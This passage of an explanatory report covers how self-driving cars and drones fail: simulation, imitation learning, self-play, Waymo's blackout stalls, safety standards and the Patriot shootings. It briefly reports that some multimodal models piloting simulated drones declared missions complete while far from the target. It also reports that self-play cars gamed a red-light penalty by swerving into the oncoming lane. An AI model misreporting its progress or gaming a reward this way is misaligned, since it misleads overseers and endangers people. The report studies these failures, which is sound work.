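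Engineers can make related conditions occur together in the simulator if they know about the relationship. That usually requires data from real flights, such as the 50 seconds Kaufmann and colleagues recorded for Swift.

### Simulators for rare road scenes

Robotaxi companies try to fill these gaps by generating specific scenes. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model, which produces simulated camera images and lidar data. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos, so it can generate things Waymo's cars have never recorded. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a car-sized tumbleweed and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

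Engineers can control a scene by describing a change in words, such as snow or nightfall, or by rearranging the road, the traffic signals and the other road users. They can also make the simulated car drive differently from the real one in a recording, to find out what would have happened. The model can turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation that includes lidar.

This helps with rare combinations, because an engineer can ask for a flood at night instead of waiting for random sampling to produce one. It helps less with hazards nobody has thought of. The model may be able to generate a glass door or a cable, but someone has to ask for one or start from a video that contains one.

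Waymo says the simulations prepare its cars for rare situations "long before" they meet them on the road, and provide a more rigorous safety benchmark. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that the company uses the model to train its driving technology on unusual scenarios. Both sources describe what the model is for, but neither compares failure rates with and without the generated scenes, so its effect on failures is unknown.

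Waymo's later recalls don't settle the question. In April 2026, two months after the company showed off its simulated flood, one of its cars detected floodwater but only slowed down, and drove into it. A simulated flood would have revealed this problem only if it covered a fast road and the test counted slowing down without stopping as a failure. Waymo has not said whether it ran such a test.

The generated sensor data also have to be realistic in the ways that affect the system's behaviour. MonoRace's simulator, for example, did not accurately reproduce the perception errors behind some of the drone's crashes. If a simulator omits the false lidar readings that heavy rain can cause, a car could handle every simulated storm and still fail in a real one. Engineers can check simulated lidar of an ordinary street against millions of miles of recordings, but they have few or no recordings of tornadoes.

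A fair measurement would compare two versions of the driving software that differ only in whether their training included generated scenes. Engineers could test both on recordings of real floods and closed lanes that neither version had trained on. Waymo has not published such a comparison.

### Large multimodal models as pilots

Another way to get variety is to start with a model already trained on a vast range of images and text. Navaratnarajah, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents*, tested 22 large multimodal models, which process both images and language, as pilots of simulated drones. None had received extra training for drone flight. Each model received views from the drone's camera and an instruction, such as to read a car's licence plate or drop a package next to a tent. It then chose one movement at a time, such as flying 20 metres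 forward.

| Pilot | Missions completed | Steps with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.8% | 4.3% |
| Gemini Robotics 1.6 | 32.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| People using the models' controls | 70.0% | 0.1% |
| People using a keyboard | 84.4% | 0.0% |

The controls explain part of the gap, since people also did worse with them. But people still completed twice as many missions as the best model under the same conditions. Gemini 3.1 Pro hit something roughly once every two or three missions, at about ten steps per mission. Gemini Robotics 1.6 completed almost as many missions with very few collisions, which shows that completing missions and avoiding obstacles are partly separate skills.

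Some models declared a mission complete while still far from the target. Others circled near landmarks until they ran out of steps, or reached the right place but misidentified what was there, for example reporting a rhino as an elephant. Navaratnarajah and colleagues also tested how well the models could locate objects and judge distances in a single image. These skills only partly predicted how the models did on missions, and a model could recognise the target in the first image but still fail to reach it.

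The main test used 30 missions, and only two or three people took part under each set of controls, so the human scores are rough. On some missions, the drone had to finish within five metres of the position a human operator had chosen, a rule that may have counted some reasonable finishing positions as failures. Stronger models have come out since, and the scores may already be out of date. The simulated missions had no sensor noise or moving obstacles, so a higher score on them would not show that a model could safely fly a real drone over a street.

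## Drones and cars that learn from human judgement

A simulator varies only the conditions its engineers thought to vary. Pilots and drivers cope with many conditions that nobody has listed, so engineers also try to use human judgement directly, by training a policy to copy people or letting a system in service ask a person for advice. Both methods need people to judge the situations in which the system goes wrong, but people often don't demonstrate those situations or don't have time to examine them.

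### How copying goes wrong

In the simplest form of imitation learning, engineers train a policy on recordings of a person doing the task. These recordings contain only situations that a competent person gets into. A good pilot steers away from a tree early, so most of the examples show a drone flying straight with trees off to the side. If the trained policy turns slightly late, the drone ends up closer to a trunk than the pilot ever was. It now needs a hard turn, but the recordings contain none, so its next action is likely to be wrong too. The policy's own error has caused a distribution shift, even though the place and the weather are the same.

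Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on the damage, which Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Let T be the number of steps in the task and ε the chance that the policy departs from the expert's action in situations the expert visits. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then

cost of the policy ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε

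The square appears because the policy can make its first error at any of T steps, and each error can spoil up to T steps. For 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, the extra cost can be of order 100, and 100 steps can't cost more than 100 in total. There is therefore no useful guarantee for a policy that matches the expert 99% of the time on the recordings.

The bound describes the worst case. If one error made every later step go wrong, an average of about 37 of the 100 steps would go wrong. If the policy recovered from each error immediately, the average would be about one.

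Recording more of the same kind of driving may not improve a policy. Ross and colleagues trained a policy to steer in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. Training on extra laps by a human expert did not make the kart fall off less often, because the laps were much alike and did not show how to recover from mistakes.

Errors can grow even faster when actions vary continuously, as in steering. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proved that when a simple policy copies a simple expert, its errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in control systems that look harmless. If a deviation grew by 10% at each step, one millimetre would become about 14 metres after 100 steps. In some systems, more complex policies or more widely spread demonstrations can avoid the problem. For policies that choose from a fixed list of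 actions, Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that a different measure of training error can remove the penalty for long tasks, according to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025).

### Labelling the learner's own mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy was to have the expert label the situations that the learner reaches. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works as follows:

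1. The expert does the task, and engineers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. That policy does the task, mistakes included. At each step the expert indicates the right action, which the computer records but does not carry out.
3. Engineers add these examples to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on the whole collection.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the policy that does best in testing.

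In early rounds, the expert can take the controls part of the time, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the training data with situations a better policy would never reach.

With enough rounds and data, the guarantee becomes

cost of the policy ≤ cost of the expert + uTε + a constant

Here ε is the error rate in the situations that the successive policies reached, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, as a driver can when a car has drifted in its lane, u is small and the extra cost is roughly Tε, or about 1 in the example. When nobody could recover, as when the car is already afloat, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

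In the kart game, DAgger's policy almost never fell off the track after five rounds of one lap each, and never after 15. The expert doesn't have to be human. Ross and colleagues also applied DAgger to Super Mario Bros., using labels from a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The policy trained only on the planner's runs often got stuck against obstacles, because the planner always jumped well before reaching them.

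### A drone among trees

In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) tried DAgger on a real 420-gram drone with a single forward-facing camera. The drone flew at a fixed speed on a light tether, and the policy decided only how far to swerve left or right. They trained one policy in a park and another in dense forest, with three rounds of DAgger each.

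| | Park | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Density of trees | One per 12 × 12 m | One per 3 × 3 m |
| Speed | About 1 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| Training flights | 1 km | 1.2 km |
| Average distance per failure | About 50 m | About 40 m |
| The same, leaving out foliage and obstacles outside the camera's view | About 120 m | About 120 m |
| Human pilot | Over 220 m without hitting a tree | About 80 m per failure |

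The drone passed a tree every 7.5 metres in the park and every five metres in the forest, so it failed about once for every seven or eight trees. That was an achievement for a cheap camera and a policy that only added up weighted image features, but the drone was still far from reliable.

After the first round, the drone sometimes hit large trees in plain view, but by the third it rarely did. Part of the improvement may have come from having more data. The researchers did not test this by training a comparison policy on the same amount of ordinary piloting, though the kart experiment did include such a comparison.

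More labels would not easily fix the remaining failures. The camera's narrow view accounted for 29.3%. Typically, the drone swerved around one tree, saw another, and turned back into the first, which was no longer in view. The policy had almost no memory of earlier images, so it could not avoid trees outside the current one. A wider lens or a memory would help more than extra training flights.

Branches, leaves and other obstacles that were hard to see caused another 31.7%. Here the researchers do partly blame the training data, which contained few such obstacles. But the pilot also struggled to tell branches from the background, and the policy couldn't learn from the pilot to avoid branches the pilot didn't see. In the forest, the pilot flew about 500 metres per failure when only tree trunks counted, and 80 metres when all obstacles did.

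Labelling was harder than piloting. The pilot's commands had no effect on the drone during labelling, so the pilot struggled to judge how sharply to turn and tended to turn too much. Ross and colleagues added a line to the screen that showed roughly where each command would take the drone. The pilot also reacted late when the drone did something unexpected, so the researchers replayed the video at a third of its speed. The pilot prevented many crashes by taking over or landing the drone, so the data often ended just before the most dangerous situations.

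The park policy also flew 100 metres through a separate, slightly denser area without crashing. A policy that failed on average once every 50 metres would do this about 14% of the time, so the flight is only weak evidence that the park policy could handle new places. A later paper on the same line of work, *Learning Transferable Policies for Monocular Reactive MAV Control* (2016), acknowledges that the method does not carry over smoothly to new environments.

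### Interventions, preferences and reasons

Few drivers would spend a whole trip labelling the correct actions while the car follows its own policy. It takes less effort for a safety driver to take over when needed. Each takeover marks a situation that the policy reached and handled badly, and the driver's next actions show how to recover from it.

A driver's corrections are an incomplete training signal. At 40 mph, a car travels about 18 metres during a one-second reaction, so the correction comes after the error that prompted it. A policy trained only on corrections may learn to recover from dangerous situations but not to avoid them. Engineers also have to decide how to interpret a driver doing nothing. If they count inaction as approval, everything the car does while the driver is inattentive is recorded as approved. In Tempe, that rule would have treated most of the last six seconds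 before the crash as good driving.

People can also compare. In preference training, a person watches two drives and picks the better one, and a program fits a score r to many such choices:

chance of preferring drive A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A drive that scores two points higher than another should win about 88% of comparisons between them. Engineers then train the policy to earn a high score. This method suits tasks that people find easier to judge than to demonstrate. The pilot who turned too sharply when labelling could probably still have said which of two flights was smoother. But the score only approximates what people want, so it can fail like any other misspecified reward.

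Other driving models explain their reasoning in words before they choose an action. People can then correct the reasoning as well as the steering, for example by pointing out that a bus is loading children. This helps only if the reasoning determines the action, and the title of *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* indicates that it often doesn't. The small language models that solved a maths problem correctly and then chose option A had the same weakness.

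All these methods need people to take part in, or at least watch, the situations that matter. Simulation can supply far more of those situations than people can. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) combines the two ideas by using a version of DAgger in a fast simulator, where the policy learns from images of traffic made up of copies of itself.

### Driving learned without human examples

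A policy can also learn to drive without human driving data. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained one at Apple by self-play. Every road user in the simulator runs the same policy, so the surrounding traffic improves as the policy does.

The Gigaflow simulator simulated up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians at a time on variants of eight maps with 136 km of road. Each received rewards for reaching its destination and staying in lane, and penalties for collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and rough driving. The weights on these rewards and penalties varied at random, so some drivers were cautious, others ran red lights, and a few drove against the traffic. Each driver had access to its own weights but not the others', so it had to cope with unexpected behaviour.

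Training covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and took less than ten days on one eight-processor machine. Most of that driving was uneventful. To keep ordinary examples from swamping rare ones in the average, the program discarded up to 80% of the examples, those in which the chosen action made little difference to the expected reward.

The policy beat the best specialised systems on three standard driving tests, two of them based on recordings of real roads. In one test, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the researchers judged that it could have avoided only five. In a longer simulation, it drove more than 3 million km between incidents. For comparison, the researchers cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for American drivers and one per 24,800 km of ride-hailing in San Francisco.

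The comparison with people is not fair. In the long simulation, every driver was a copy of the policy set to put safety first, and the researchers reduced the random disturbances used in training. The policy also received the positions and speeds of nearby road users instead of detecting them with cameras, so it could not mistake rain for the ground or miss a cable. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that all their work was in simulation and largely left out perception.

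Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to follow Gigaflow's method in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, and their results show how much depends on the details. They trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use them on a real car. On one set of test routes, their two policies scored 29 and 30 out of 100, while Gigaflow scored 93. Their networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and had much less training, none of it on the test's maps. *TerraZero* (2026) points out that Gigaflow had trained on maps derived from the same simulator.

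Some of the failures came from the reward. The Tartu simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalised cars for crossing it. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected, the car went around the line by swinging into the oncoming lane. Most of the others arose because the test defined a violation differently. The cars also ignored many stop signs when nobody else was near, because the reward gave them no incentive to stop. Gigaflow committed very few red-light violations, though its reward seems to have been similar, and Sisask and colleagues do not know why.

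Self-play still depends on human judgement, because people write the reward, choose the maps and decide what counts as running a red light.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

Self-play can also teach a policy driving conventions that people don't follow. If every car in a simulator passes on the left, passing on the left works perfectly, and nothing in training teaches the policy what people do. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) measured how much human driving data it takes to correct this.

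They first trained a small policy to copy recordings of human driving. Then they trained a second one by self-play, with a simple reward for reaching its goal without crashing or leaving the road, and penalised it for differing from the copy:

training loss = self-play loss + λ × difference from the copy's choices

As in DAgger, they compared the two policies' choices in situations that the second policy reached, but the advice came from an imperfect copy instead of a person. The results below come from 10,000 new nine-second scenes in which the other road users repeated recorded human movements.

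| Training | Scenes with an at-fault collision | Scenes in which the car left the road |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play and 10 minutes of human driving | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play and 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play and 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Imitation of 30 minutes | 12.5% | 16.8% |
| Imitation of 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Half an hour of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, but the cars left the road about twice as often. As a result, the share of scenes in which the car reached its goal without a collision or road departure barely changed, rising from 96.7% to 96.8%. When the policies drove only among their own copies, the same data cut the collision rate from 1.0% to 0.2%. Neither test establishes how the policy would perform among real drivers, because the first used recorded drivers who couldn't react to it and the second had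 no human drivers.

This suggests that a car can learn to control itself and avoid obstacles through vast amounts of practice in simulation, and can use human examples to learn what other people expect. *SPACeR* (2025) takes a similar approach but uses a large model of human driving to guide self-play.

### The San Francisco blackout

Once a system is in service, people can supply judgement case by case. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that Waymo's remote agents advise a car when it sends a request for help, but don't take control of it. On 20 December 2025, hundreds of cars needed advice at about the same time.

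A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the blackout caused a spike in requests and a backlog, and cars stood at intersections while they waited for answers.

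Just over 800 robotaxis stalled a total of 1,593 times, The Voice of San Francisco reports. Some accounts refer to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure counts stoppages, and some cars stalled more than once. There was about one stoppage for every four or five dark signals crossed. Each stoppage lasted at least two minutes, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

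The city's transport authority, SFCTA, reports that at least three cars hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Crews had to retrieve more than 60 cars by hand. The city's emergency staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold.

A queue can grow this fast even if the number of requests only triples. Suppose 20 agents are on duty and each takes 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On a normal day, cars send 20 requests a minute and hardly wait. If a blackout raises that to 60, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 stationary cars are waiting and holding up traffic, and a car that sends a new request waits seven and a half minutes for an agent. These figures are invented. Waymo told the city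 in March 2026 that it had about 70 remote agents for some 3,000 cars across the country.

Each car's request was reasonable in isolation. Waymo says it introduced the confirmations out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and that they had worked in smaller outages. Asking made sense when an answer took seconds, but once answers took minutes, a car that stopped to ask could be more dangerous than one that crossed carefully. The wait evidently wasn't given enough weight in the decision to ask.

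The blackout was a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several units or safeguards fail together. Remote assistance works well when cars request help one at a time, but the cars share a limited pool of agents, which runs out when the same uncertainty makes every car request help at once.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure", not a failure of the cars' software. That fits the evidence that the cars could cross most dark signals. But the cars' policy determined when they asked and where they waited, so the software was part of the problem too. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that the industry's standard should set a minimum for what counts as a safe state when a car can't continue. A car that pulled over before asking would block far less traffic than one that stopped in the junction,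 however long the answer took.

### Hurried and poorly informed advice

An agent who answers promptly can still be wrong, as the one in Michigan was when answering "No" to a question about a school bus. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes how people and automated systems fail together, using an invented air traffic control system that recommends landing orders. A controller with too little time to understand a recommendation may accept it anyway, which the paper calls misuse, or learn to ignore the system altogether, which the paper calls disuse.

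Waymo's agents advise the car instead of receiving its advice, but time pressure could affect them similarly. Suppose a car would make a dangerous move in one of every 100 cases it asks about. If an attentive agent catches 95% of these, one request in 2,000 still leads to a dangerous move. If a long queue leads agents to approve requests after a glance and they catch only half, the rate rises to one in 200. Faster answers can therefore shorten the queue but weaken the protection agents are there to provide. No public evidence shows that agents made such errors during the blackout.

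Agents who work far away may also lack context. Waymo's agents are in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, and a San Francisco supervisor asked how people at that distance could assess an emergency in the city. The company's Chinmay Jain replied that their location had "no implications" for the outage. That is plausible for the backlog, which came from the number of requests, but a distant agent may still be unable to tell from a car's cameras that a fire engine is about to need the lane. According to School Bus Fleet, a report by Senator Edward Markey found that a substantial share of Waymo's agents had no US driving licence. Waymo and six other companies refused to tell Markey how often their agents step in, so outsiders can't work out how much the cars' safety depends on them.

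ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that Jain told the city Waymo can now notify its whole fleet of a regional blackout, so cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Waymo has also increased staffing for major incidents but has not said by how much. From July 2026, a California law required companies to let first responders reach a human operator within 30 seconds. That month, after gridlock involving Waymo's cars during the Fourth of July celebrations, the mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

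Notifying the fleet removes the bottleneck by replacing thousands of human decisions with one. It also removes whatever protection the individual checks gave at dark traffic signals, and Waymo has not published how often an agent told a car not to cross. If the company misjudges when its cars can safely go without those checks, the mistake will affect every car in the area at once.

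## How these failures differ from those of conventional engineered systems

Long before robotaxis existed, engineers worried that one mistake could disable many machines. They made aircraft, power stations and cars safer by measuring how often parts break, adding spares and checking that the spares did not share a weakness. These methods do little to prevent a car with every part intact from driving into a closed lane. But not every feature of the recent failures is new. Older machines also caused harm without a broken part, including a missile system whose software followed written rules.

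### Failure rates and spare parts

Conventional safety engineering begins with parts that wear out. As the chipmaker Microchip explains, nobody can tell when a particular resistor will fail, but engineers can predict statistically how many in a large batch will. They often express the rate in FIT ("failures in time"). According to In Compliance Magazine, 1 FIT is one failure per billion hours.

Engineers then trace how broken parts could lead to an accident. Model Engineering Solutions' *ISO 26262-Compliant Safety Analysis Methods* lists several techniques for this. In a failure mode and effects analysis, engineers take each part in turn and work out what would happen if it failed. In a fault tree, they start from the accident and work back to the failures that could cause it. In Compliance Magazine gives the example of an indicator that stays dark if a resistor fails, if a capacitor fails,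 or if both of its lamps burn out. Suppose the resistor and the capacitor each fail on one use in 10,000, and each lamp on one use in 100. Then

chance of no light ≈ 1/10,000 + 1/10,000 + (1/100 × 1/100) = 3 in 10,000

Two unreliable lamps, with one as a spare, are together as dependable as the resistor. Similarly, if two parts each fail once in 1,000 uses and their failures are independent, both will fail together only once in a million uses.

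If one cause can disable both parts, much of this benefit disappears. Suppose a tenth of each part's failures come from a power surge that also destroys the other. Both parts then fail together about once in 10,000 uses, a hundred times as often as simple multiplication would predict. This is called a common-cause failure, and it can disable many spares at once. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) recounts the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, which had 13 backup generators. An earthquake cut the plant's outside power and sent waves of more than 40 feet over its 30-foot flood walls, and the water disabled 12 of the generators.

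ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), applies these methods to the electrical and electronic systems in cars. Manufacturers assign each system a safety level from A to D, with D the strictest. At level D, dangerous random hardware failures must not exceed one in 100 million hours, or 10 FIT (Texas Instruments, 2020).

That limit is so strict that if all 4,488 cars in Waymo's November 2026 recalls ran for 16 hours a day, hardware that only just met it would cause about one dangerous failure across the whole fleet every four years. Waymo's cars had 11 closed-lane incidents in six weeks that autumn, and no published account attributes any of them to a broken part.

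ISO 26262 also covers systematic failures, such as a coding error that makes software depart from its specification. These failures have no wear-out rate, because every copy contains the error from the first day. The standard therefore sets requirements for how engineers specify, review and test a system, which become stricter at higher safety levels.

### A standard for hazards without a fault

ISO 26262 assumes that a system would be safe if it did what its designers intended. The first edition (ISO, 2011) explicitly excluded the normal performance of systems such as adaptive cruise control. A car can meet every hardware and software requirement and still be dangerous because its designers intended the wrong behavior or its sensors can't do what the design needs.

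ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) addresses those hazards. It describes how a functional insufficiency goes unnoticed in the design until a particular circumstance, called a triggering condition, activates it and the vehicle does something hazardous. In one of the standard's examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on the highway. The insufficiency is the system's poor recognition, and the triggering condition is whatever made that sign look like a vehicle.

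The two standards divide up the causes of harm roughly as follows. The examples apply ISO's categories to events like those in earlier sections.

| Cause | Standard |
|---|---|
| A processor in the brake controller fails | ISO 26262 |
| A coding error makes the software depart from its specification | ISO 26262 |
| The car detects deep water, but its policy is only to slow down | ISO 21448 |
| A remote agent gives the car a wrong answer | ISO 21448 |
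| A driver who should be watching the road looks at a phone | ISO 21448 |
| An attacker takes over the car | ISO/SAE 21434, on cybersecurity |

To apply ISO 21448, engineers first look for insufficiencies and the conditions that could trigger them. They then change the system, restrict where it may operate, or arrange for someone else to take control, and they test it in known hazardous scenarios. Waymo's suspension of freeway driving was one such restriction. Engineers also have to look for unknown hazardous scenarios, for example through long road tests, and keep watching for them once the vehicle is in service.

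That search is much less certain than adding up failure rates, because a manufacturer can test 10,000 resistors but can't list every arrangement of cones, workers and signs that a car will meet. ISO notes that perception errors, fragile algorithms and unexpected decisions matter particularly for systems that use machine learning, but the standard applies equally to a cruise control with hand-written code that follows too closely.

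The boundary between the two standards isn't sharp either. ISO acknowledges that one could regard functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, but treats them separately because they need different remedies. The Oregon drone crashes fall close to the boundary, since a software update introduced the false readings but the design also relied on a single kind of sensor. ISO 21448 covers only road vehicles, so it does not apply to Amazon's drones. ISO marked the standard for revision in October 2025.

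### The Patriot shootings

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The Patriot uses radar to detect approaching missiles and aircraft, classifies them and fires interceptors, either with an operator's approval or automatically. Scharre, a specialist in military technology, classes many modern weapons as rule-based, and accounts of the shootings mention no learned component in the Patriot.

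The first shooting took place on 23 or 24 March (accounts differ). The software classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. A separate system for identifying friendly aircraft should have corrected the error, but it worked badly. The operator accepted the classification and authorised the launch. The crew had about one minute to decide, according to a British inquiry cited in *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of software in military accidents.

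The second shooting, on 2 April, began with a false radar track of a ballistic missile. The pulses of Patriot radars could produce such tracks when the radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft. The crew responded by bringing the battery to "ready", either not knowing or forgetting that it was set to fire automatically. It fired at once, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18. Army investigators could not establish why the interceptor homed in on that aircraft.

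Both batteries were doing the job the Army had bought them for, and neither Scharre nor Ding reports an attack on them or a broken part. In ISO 21448's terms, conditions in Iraq triggered functional insufficiencies in the Patriot. It was pursuing the right goal, protecting troops from missiles, but with wrong information about what was in the sky. Autonomous systems could therefore fail in ordinary operation without having learned anything from data.

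The Tornado shooting also shows how a human safeguard can lose its independence from the software it is meant to check. Army investigators criticised Patriot crews for "trusting the system without question". As an invented example, suppose software misidentifies one aircraft in 1,000, and an operator who checks the evidence independently misses one in 100 of those errors. Together they would misidentify one aircraft in 100,000. If the operator instead accepts the software's classification without checking nine times out of ten, the rate rises to about one in 1,100, barely better than with no operator.

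The Patriot's failure rate depends on whether one counts observations or engagements. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties past 60 batteries, so the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If they made two million observations, the two shootings of friendly aircraft would be a failure rate of one in a million. But by Scharre's count, the Patriot engaged only 11 targets in the war, and two of them (18%) were friendly. Ding counts 12 engagements, three of which (25%) involved friendly aircraft. In the third, a Patriot locked its radar onto a US F-16, and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile.

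Scharre and Ding disagree about whether anyone could have prevented the shootings. Scharre presents them as "normal accidents", which are bound to happen eventually in complicated systems that react too fast for people to intervene. Ding objects that the Army already knew about several of the problems. Exercises had revealed poor identification of friendly aircraft, and testers had found that the software could mistake aircraft for radar-homing missiles. By then the contractor had settled the design, and changing it was difficult and expensive. Ding's explanation fits the Tornado shooting better. He accepts that the false track in the second shooting was harder to foresee.

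### Copies that fail together

Two independent parts that each fail once in 1,000 uses will fail together once in a million uses, but two copies of one policy with the same failure rate will fail together once in 1,000 when they receive the same inputs, because they make the same decisions. A second computer running the same policy therefore protects a car against a broken computer, but not against a wrong decision.

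The same is true of a fleet. Suppose 100 drivers approach a confusing lane closure, and each has an independent 1% chance of misreading it. On average, one driver enters the closed lane, and the chance that ten or more do is less than one in ten million. Now suppose 100 robotaxis run the same policy, which misreads 1% of closures, and all respond alike. The average is still one car per closure, but all 100 cars enter the closed lane at one closure in 100, and none enter at the rest. Real cars arrive at different times and see slightly different scenes, which weakens the effect. Even so, two of Amazon's drones hit the same crane, and seven Waymos drove between cones in the Bay Area on one day.

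Scharre regards this as a major difference between machines and people, because while one person can make a terrible mistake, thousands of people are very unlikely to make the same one in the same way. That is true, but people's mistakes are not fully independent either. Patriot crews shared training and excessive trust, and five human drivers passed the school bus on East Oltorf Street within a short time, perhaps partly because others had.

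Conventional software can fail in unison as readily as learned software can. Scharre describes eight F-22 fighters that lost their onboard computer systems when they crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Every F-22 carried the same conventional code, which could not handle the change of date. The failure involved no enemy interference or worn parts.

The usual protection is a second system that works differently, like the squat switches on Amazon's older drone. This is harder to arrange for a learned policy. Two networks with different designs may both miss a crane if they learn from the same recordings and those recordings include no cranes. Different sensors, or a hand-written rule that can overrule the network, are more independent than a second network trained on the same data.

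### Checking a repair

After a conventional failure, investigators can often find a cracked bolt or a burnt-out chip, and inspectors can check that the replacement is sound. When a hazard comes from a written rule, such as Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking, engineers can read the code and confirm that the delay has been removed. But a learned policy usually has no line of code for "stay out of closed lanes". That behaviour depends on many parameters, and engineers can't predict what the car will do at the next closure by reading them.

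Learned networks can also make mistakes that people would not expect. Scharre cites an experiment in which image-recognition networks identified patterns resembling static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence. The networks were usually as accurate as people, but their next error is hard to predict because their errors were unlike human ones.

Conventional software is easier to inspect in principle, but large programs are still too big to check completely. According to Scharre, the industry averages 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, and rigorous testing has cut that to between 0.1 and 0.5 in some cases. Even at the lowest of those rates, the F-35 fighter's more than 20 million lines would contain about 2,000 errors. NASA eliminated all known errors in the space shuttle's software, but that program had only about 500,000 lines and teams of engineers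 worked on it intensively. The biggest difference from a learned policy is that an engineer can still examine a particular repair to the F-35's code line by line.

Engineers have to test a repair to a learned policy by trying it many times. They can avoid this by putting a written rule around the policy, as MonoRace did by having its drone ignore implausible accelerometer readings. Such a rule is easy to read, but it protects only against the failure the engineers had in mind.

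Retraining a policy to fix one fault can also change its behaviour in unrelated situations, whereas fitting a new brake pad doesn't change how a car steers. Hand-written software has a milder version of this problem, because a change to one feature can conflict with another, as Waymo's August 2025 release did when its cars met school buses. Macrae's *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2022) reports that Uber could put new software on public roads without its passing a defined set of track tests.

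Updating a whole robotaxi fleet may permanently fix a narrowly defined mistake, such as entering a freeway past one type of ramp sign. It is less likely to fix a broader category such as entering closed lanes, which a car can do in many ways. Waymo's cars kept passing school buses and entering closed lanes after successive updates. An article on Robohub is therefore too optimistic about these broader categories. It says that when a robotaxi makes a mistake, its developers find the cause and correct the whole fleet, so that particular mistake "will generally never happen again", while people go on having the same kinds of crash year after year.

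Leaving software alone can be worse than updating it. In 1991, a Patriot missile defense system failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Ding explains that its computer became less precise the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, a US Air Force software team made the operation safer by repairing an overloaded flight-planning tool within 12 hours, with the help of its users.

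### Passing the hard test and failing the easy one

Engineers rarely test a structure under every possible load. If a crane lifts ten tonnes safely, they can assume it will lift five in the same position, so a few severe tests can replace many mild ones.

In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) tested whether an automated driving system that passes a test also passes easier versions of it. They ran eight openly available autopilots, four modular and four end-to-end learned, in simulated merges, lane changes and intersections where another vehicle had priority. Suppose a car needs four seconds to reach the point where its path meets another car's, and the other car approaches at 15 metres per second. The first car can go first only if the other car is at least 60 metres from that point. If it can do this safely with the other car at 60 metres, it could do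 the same with the other car at 80, so the second test is strictly easier.

Five of the eight autopilots passed some harder tests but then failed easier ones on safety:

| Autopilot | Design | Easier tests failed, as a share of all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Modular | 3.9% of lane changes |
| InterFuser | End-to-end | 1.7% of merges, 3.8% of lane changes |
| MILE | End-to-end | 7.3% of intersections with traffic lights |
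| Transfuser | End-to-end | 4.2% of merges |
| LMDrive | End-to-end | 4.9% of merges |

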